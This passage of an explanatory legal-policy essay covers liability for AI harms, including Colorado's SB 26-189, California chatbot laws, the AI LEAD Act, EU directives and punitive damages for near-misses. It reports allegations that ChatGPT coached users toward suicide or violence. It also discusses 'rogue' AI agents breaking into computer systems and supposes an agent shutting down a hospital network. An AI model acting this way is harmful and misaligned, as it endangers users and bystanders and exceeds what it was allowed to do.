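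A weakness of having a single enforcer is that one company's agreement with that official can suspend enforcement of the whole statute, as xAI's agreement with Weiser did after the company sued him. If the act had included a private right to sue, a rejected applicant could still have sued once the law took effect, despite the agreement.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It drops the duty of care, the bias assessments and the risk-management programs, leaving mostly disclosure requirements. A deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology in a decision and, within 30 days of turning someone down, explain the technology's role. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable." Rodriguez sponsored this bill too, but told a committee he was not happy with it. In Woodruff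 (2026), *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, he blames the technology companies' spending and the Trump administration's change of direction.

The attorney general is still the only enforcer, and the maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must give it 60 days to do so before taking action, unless the company acted knowingly or has committed the violation before. The governor's working group had proposed a cure period of up to 90 days and no expiration date for the provision, which Rodriguez called a "get-out-of-jail-free card." The provision now expires in 2030. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's case could delay it.

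The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) makes a violation of its terms a deceptive trade practice. Coloradans can normally sue over such practices themselves, so legislators had to expressly remove that right for this law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that individuals cannot hold companies accountable in court for violating their rights, and that many of the industries most likely to use such technology are exempt.

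### What a rejected applicant in Colorado can still do

Someone who suspects discrimination can still bring every claim that existed before. A job applicant can go to the state's civil rights agency and then to court under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, or sue under the federal statutes that Derek Mobley used against Workday. Federal lending and housing laws also let people sue.

SB 26-189 strengthens these claims because people learn from the notices that software was involved, and companies must keep their records for three years. The law also provides that a developer, as well as a deployer, may be liable for discrimination under state law when customers use the developer's product as intended. A plaintiff in Colorado should therefore not need Mobley's argument about agents, though no court has yet applied the provision.

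Dividing the fault could cost that plaintiff money. Courts must allocate liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault, and neither is responsible for the other's share unless existing law already makes it so. If a jury puts a rejected applicant's loss at $100,000 and assigns 70 percent of the fault to the developer, the employer owes $30,000. The applicant has to collect the other $70,000 from the developer, which may be a startup with no money. But the law voids contracts in which one company agrees to cover what the other owes for its own discrimination, so a large developer can't push that cost onto its customers.

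People whose rejection had nothing to do with race, age or another protected trait are worse off. If a landlord's software confuses an applicant with someone of the same name who was once evicted, the applicant can request a correction and a human review. If the landlord ignores the request, the applicant's only recourse under SB 26-189 is to complain to the attorney general. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act may help, because it lets people sue over inaccurate background reports, but it won't cover every landlord that builds its own scoring tool.

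### California: chatbots on one side, everything else on the other

California's legislature has been readier than Colorado's to let people sue, but only over some kinds of AI.

SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models (the largest and most capable ones), would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and had the attorney general enforce that duty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their cost and size instead of the risks of their use. In September 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Only employees punished for raising safety concerns can sue under SB 53.

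AB 1018 is California's counterpart to the Colorado act. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, introduced a 2023 bill on the same subject that included a private right to sue, but it died in committee. AB 1018 instead relies on public lawyers for enforcement, including the attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys. It passed the Assembly in 2025, but Bauer-Kahan postponed the Senate vote that September.

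California does allow private suits against operators of companion chatbots. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires them to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, attorneys' fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The injury requirement should keep out suits like *Rosenbach*, in which nobody had misused the boy's thumbprint. But the legislature repeated one of Illinois's mistakes by not defining what counts as one violation. If an app skipped 100 reminders to one child, a court would have to decide whether its operator owes $1,000 or $100,000.

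On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. It would also have let injured children sue for actual and punitive damages. Explaining the veto, Newsom said the restrictions were broad enough to amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, but he did not object to the lawsuits.

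Washington and Oregon followed with chatbot laws in 2026, and both allow private suits. Oregon's law sets damages at $1,000 per violation. Washington's allows suits under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which covers injuries to "business or property" but not physical injuries, so parents whose child has died would still need to bring a negligence or product liability claim.

Legislators have mostly refused to create a private right to enforce new duties such as testing, notice and human review, but they have allowed some private suits over AI. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment from January 2026, and workers can sue under that act after filing a charge with the state.

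One reason is probably that a chatbot law has sympathetic plaintiffs and few likely defendants, while a law on automated decisions exposes every bank, hospital and large employer in the state to lawsuits, and they all have lobbyists. A better reason applies to frontier safety, where a developer's failure to publish its safety framework hasn't hurt any particular person. That reason doesn't apply to automated decisions, because a tenant refused an apartment over a software error has been hurt in an ordinary way and may have no other claim.

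### The case for public enforcement

*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the fullest argument against private suits over AI. Goldberg and Hansen are lawyers at Shook Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defends companies. They accept that injured people should be able to sue for compensation, but say existing law already allows it. They oppose letting private lawyers collect penalties for violations of AI rules.

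Supporters of leaving enforcement to attorneys general argue mainly that public officials can use judgment about whom to penalize. When an AI system goes wrong, the fault may lie with the developer, the deployer or the user, and finding out can take months. An attorney general can investigate before accusing anyone, let a careful company correct its mistake and save the penalties for bad actors. Other companies can then learn from a settlement what the law requires. Supporters argue that a private lawyer working for a share of the money sues first and looks for the violation that affects the most people, because each person adds to the damages.

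The best evidence for guaranteeing companies a chance to fix violations before enforcement comes from California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta reported in 2021 that 75 percent of companies sent a notice under the state's privacy law came into compliance. That figure covers only companies that received a notice, and the guarantee gives companies less reason to comply before one arrives. California ended the guarantee in 2023.

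Goldberg and Hansen are persuasive about suits without injury, but less so about the tenant with the wrong name. As they say, discrimination, fraud and misrepresentation are already actionable, but a plain mistake often isn't.

### What public enforcers have done about AI

Public enforcers have brought some of the largest AI cases. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people toward violence or suicide. OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and that new policies should apply to the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

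These suits have an advantage over the families' cases. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they rest mainly on consumer protection law, so they may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. A state can win on that question without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta and won $942 million. The states can also seek remedies that a bereaved family would struggle to get. They want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

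The public suits came after the private ones, however. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, ten months after the Raines did. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, fifteen months after Megan Garcia did and in the same month that she settled. Texas had also sued Facebook after private plaintiffs did. By the time the states sued, families had already put many of the central allegations on the public record, though the order doesn't prove that the private suits caused the public ones. The states' approach isn't especially consistent either, since eight courts are applying eight statutes to one chatbot.

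The FTC has sometimes moved faster. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after its software wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But the agency's priorities change with its leadership, so companies can't rely on it for consistency. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, and in December 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the order, saying it burdened innovation. In September 2025 it demanded information about companion chatbots from seven companies as part of a study.

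The other difficulty is that the attorney general has little money for enforcement. Colorado's legislature gave the office $46,190 to implement SB 26-189 in the year the law takes effect. That funds 0.4 of a position and is little more than the sum of two maximum penalties. The Colorado General Assembly (2026) budgeted no extra staff for 2027–28, the law's first full fiscal year. Weiser's office can move people from other work, and in August it filed draft rules for this law and for a separate law on chatbots, according to the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026). But the patient investigations that Goldberg and Hansen describe require staff. In big cases, states often make up for a lack of staff by hiring private firms for a share of the recovery, which brings back the profit motive.

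### Safe harbors

Some legislators would keep private lawsuits but protect companies that meet certain conditions. Goldberg and Hansen favor this approach and want compliance with an AI law to be a complete defense.

As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general license private bodies to set safety standards and inspect AI models. A developer with a certificate from one of these bodies would have gained a defense against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage. Supporters argued that specialists could judge a model better than a jury and could update their standards faster than a legislature. The obvious objection is that developers would choose, and presumably pay, their own inspectors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies in the same way, and the agencies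 gave top ratings to securities that failed.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from liability for AI errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish how it designed and tested the model and explain the model's limits to the professionals who use it, but it would not need a certifier's approval. Reckless or fraudulent developers would get no protection. A patient harmed by a wrong AI diagnosis could still sue the doctor for malpractice, but might recover nothing from anyone if the doctor had used the tool carefully. The bill would not affect the chatbot deaths, because the users dealt with ChatGPT directly, not through a professional.

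Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would shield developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms," meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would not require anyone to assess the quality of the protocol. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

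SB 3444 is the hardest of the three to defend. Under the bill, a merely careless developer could be liable for an accident that killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but not for one that killed 100. Supporters could argue that the threat of a lawsuit adds little because losses on that scale would bankrupt any developer, but that is a reason to require insurance, which would at least pay the victims.

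None of the three bills had become law by the spring of 2026. All three rely on the threat of the lawsuits they would limit, because a developer has little reason to seek a certificate or publish a protocol unless it expects someone could otherwise sue and win.

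## Product liability for AI developers: the AI LEAD Act, later bills and the European directive

Several proposals in Congress would instead make AI developers easier to sue. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) describes a framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced in September 2023. The framework mostly concerns a licensing body for developers of advanced models, but its text in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) also calls for "private rights of action" when AI systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms that courts recognize. It did not settle what a plaintiff would have to prove, or who would pay if a developer and a deployer were both at fault. A bill that Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced two years later is much more specific.

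### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. It classifies AI systems as products, which would defeat OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a developer is liable if it:

- failed to take reasonable care in designing the system, and so caused the harm;
- failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
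- made an express promise about the system that turned out to be false; or
- sold or distributed the system in a defective, unreasonably dangerous condition.

Only the claim for a dangerous defect carries strict liability, under which a developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care." That claim also covers foreseeable misuse, which matters because OpenAI blames misuse for Adam Raine's death.

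A plaintiff who says the design was defective must normally prove that a reasonable alternative, such as a chatbot that ends conversations about suicide methods, would have reduced the risk. The plaintiff does not have to prove this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable." Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define that phrase. A jury may also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, and a product that violates a safety statute counts as defective for the risks the statute addresses. Complying with such a statute helps the developer but is not the complete defense that Goldberg and Hansen want.

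The rule on alternative designs has a drafting problem because it uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" from strict liability but refers to the subsection on careless design. Read literally, it would not require strict liability plaintiffs to propose a safer design. Developers would certainly argue that Congress did not intend this, and a lot of money would depend on the answer because plaintiffs usually need expert witnesses to redesign a model.

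A plaintiff who claims a failure to warn must show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. Developers need not warn of obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18.

Under the bill, a deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system in a way the developer did not authorize or anticipate, or deliberately misuses it and causes harm. An employer that uses hiring software as intended would face no liability if the developer is in court and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the employer can be held liable in its place and then seek reimbursement. This is better for plaintiffs than Colorado's law, under which a rejected applicant can collect a bankrupt startup's share only from the startup.

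The bill defines "harm" to include financial and reputational injury as well as death, physical injury and emotional distress. The Colorado tenant whose landlord's software confused two people with the same name could therefore sue the software's developer without proving discrimination. A landlord that built its own tool would count as a developer. But the bill provides no statutory damages, so a lawyer might not take the case if the tenant lost only an application fee.

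The bill would bar developers and deployers from using contracts or terms of service to waive rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability. That probably covers arbitration clauses, but the bill doesn't mention arbitration. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though the consumer law at issue banned waivers, because Congress had not clearly ruled out arbitration. If the sponsors want these cases heard in court, they should name arbitration in the ban.

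The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court. The bill doesn't list businesses, even though its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer." If an AI agent shut down a hospital's network, the patients would have a claim but the hospital might not.

People would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. That period would pause while the injured person was a minor or lacked the mental capacity to make legal decisions. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment if the suit was filed afterward. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this raises due-process and fairness concerns. The fairness concern is reasonable for strict liability, since a developer cannot go back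 and redesign a model it released in 2023. It is weaker for negligence, because developers already owed people reasonable care.

The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states provide stronger protection. This matters in California, where plaintiffs would want to keep the consumer-expectation test.

### The arguments over the bill, and where it stands

Hawley compares AI to a toy car, whose maker parents can sue if a defect injures their child (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). The bill does not prescribe how companies should build their systems, according to the sponsors' summary (Durbin and Hawley, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*). Companies would choose their own precautions and pay if those failed. Axios' *Making companies liable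 could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the economic argument that a company expecting to pay for harm has a reason to test for it before release.

The bill's endorsers include child-safety groups, the AI company Bria AI and the main association of American trial lawyers, whose members would bring the suits. But Leake & Andersson trace part of the bill to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state legislation with its business members.

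The toy car comparison is imperfect because a toy maker can test most of what a child will do with a toy, while people use a chatbot for nearly everything. The bill's definition of AI is also broad enough to cover some ordinary software, including programs that make predictions with fixed statistical formulas. The findings declare that the bill does not implicate "expressive speech," but that declaration will not bind a judge who thinks a chatbot's answers are speech.

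The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. It had received no vote by August 2026, when PRIA's *AI LEAD Act* listed Hawley, the Democrat Peter Welch and the independent Angus King as cosponsors. In May PRIA had also listed the Republican Marsha Blackburn. The bill will expire in January 2027, when Durbin retires from the Senate.

### The 2026 proposals

Blackburn included similar product liability claims in her much larger draft bill in March 2026. The draft would let private plaintiffs sue, but it would also displace some state AI laws, including those on catastrophic risk from frontier models. According to PYMNTS, it would require audits for political bias and end Section 230. Developers would face fewer state rules in exchange for more exposure to lawsuits, which is roughly the bargain that failed in the privacy bills.

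Whether such a bargain helps injured people depends on what happens to state tort law, which includes negligence and product liability. Hujber reports that a House draft from June 2026 would preempt state laws on developing AI models but keep common-law remedies. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a federal duty of care in September, along with power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the government alone could enforce that duty, and the override covered negligence claims, injured people would be worse off than they are now.

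Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy also want to address AI agents that break into computer systems. Their bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal hacking penalties to both. On October 1, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described the bill as forthcoming, while Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the senators had introduced it.

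The federal hacking statute already lets victims sue, but it generally requires intentional access. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told Hawley's subcommittee that intent requirements written for human offenders could limit hacking laws in some of these cases. A recklessness standard would help, but recklessness is still harder to prove than negligence because it usually requires proof that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

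Other Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about falling behind China. The White House preferred safety commitments that AI executives signed in September, which President Trump called "morally binding." After Anthropic disclosed a breach in October, his AI task force warned companies to report and fix such incidents but did not specify a penalty, according to Eastland. A hospital that lost its network for a day could not collect compensation under the commitments or the warning.

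Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties, meaning bystanders like Suzanne Adams, to sue developers over what their AI agents do. On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats who want to enact either plan will need to bring it to the Congress that meets in January 2027.

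### The European Union's two directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products put on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules. Someone injured by an older chatbot may therefore have to argue that a later update made it a new product.

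Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its manufacturer is strictly liable for defects. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, so chatbot companies may argue, as Character Technologies did in Florida, that the complaint is really about words.

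The European directive's rules on evidence help claimants considerably. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product violated mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

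American plaintiffs gain less from disclosure rules because they can already demand documents once a case is under way. The presumptions would be the bigger change for them. The AI LEAD Act says only that a defect "may be inferred" from certain accidents.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial loss. Derek Mobley could not have used it against Workday, nor could the tenant with the wrong name. They would have to rely on equality law or on the EU's data protection regulation, which provides its own right to compensation.

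The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those cases. It would have kept each country's rules on fault but let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, a court could then have presumed that the breach caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Europe will therefore soon have strong rules for people whom AI physically injures, but people whom it wrongly turns down will have to rely on rules that vary by country.

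### Could lawsuits prevent a catastrophe?

All these laws assume that the company can pay for the harm. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, addresses the case where it can't. No developer could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and after a bad enough one there might be no courts to sue in, so the threat of compensation does little to discourage a developer from taking that risk. Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages that reflect the larger danger, even if nobody acted with malice.

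Suppose a developer releases an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, for which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm is $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10 chance of a near-miss, in which the agent shuts down a hospital network and does $20 million of damage before engineers stop it. Ordinary damages for the near-miss would cost the developer $2 million on average, or 0.2% of the $1 billion. For the developer to bear the full $1 billion in expectation, the court would have to award $1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion in punitive damages after the near-miss.

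A safeguard that halved both probabilities would then save the developer about $500 million on average, so it would be worth buying for $300 million. With ordinary damages alone, it would save only $1 million, and buying it at that price would make no financial sense.

The calculation is simple, but a court would have to estimate the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $100 million instead of $10 billion, and experts on AI risk disagree by at least that factor of 100. Weil can fairly reply that a rough estimate is better than the law's current figure, which is effectively zero.

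Constitutional limits on punitive damages are a more serious obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of $10 billion on top of $20 million in compensation would be 500 times. The Court did uphold an award 526 times the actual damages in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, who would include almost everyone killed in a catastrophe. Many states also require proof of malice or something close to it. Weil's proposal would probably need new statutes, and courts might still find the awards unconstitutional.

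Insolvency is a problem for near-misses too. A startup with $2 billion in assets can lose only $2 billion, so a 1 in 10 chance of a $10 billion award costs it $200 million on average, a fifth of what the theory requires. Weil would make developers carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect models and charge more for dangerous ones. This works well for cars because insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but they have no record of AI catastrophes. California also forbids insurance against punitive damages, so its legislature would have to change that rule first. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) suggests making the government the insurer of last resort and charging developers for the coverage.

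Causation is hard to prove when a criminal uses the model. Arnold (2023) told senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious uses of AI. A developer would probably blame the criminal, as OpenAI has done over the Florida State shooting. Large awards could also make developers hide near-misses. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, which in principle encourages companies to be open. Weil's plan depends on near-misses becoming public, so it would also need mandatory incident reporting.

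The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published two model bills for states in July 2026. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm, treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. The institute argues in its summary (2026) that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories control the evidence. Illinois's SB 3444 would instead limit developers' liability for such harm.

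The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026) deals with defective models more generally. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The institute says it would also void contracts that push a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. Both bills would make it easier to win a lawsuit against a developer. But strict liability does not help a bankrupt developer pay, so a state that adopted these bills would still need an insurance requirement or a compensation fund.

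### Public opinion

Polls show broad support for regulating AI but provide less evidence of support for private lawsuits. In spring 2025, 80 percent of 3,128 US adults surveyed by Gallup said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. The question did not cover who should enforce those rules. In a 2025 YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, about nine in ten voters agreed that families should have a right to sue an AI company whose products contributed to harms to their child such as suicide or sexual exploitation. Few people would be likely to disagree given those examples, so the result is weak evidence of support for suits by rejected job applicants or for fixed damages without proof of loss.
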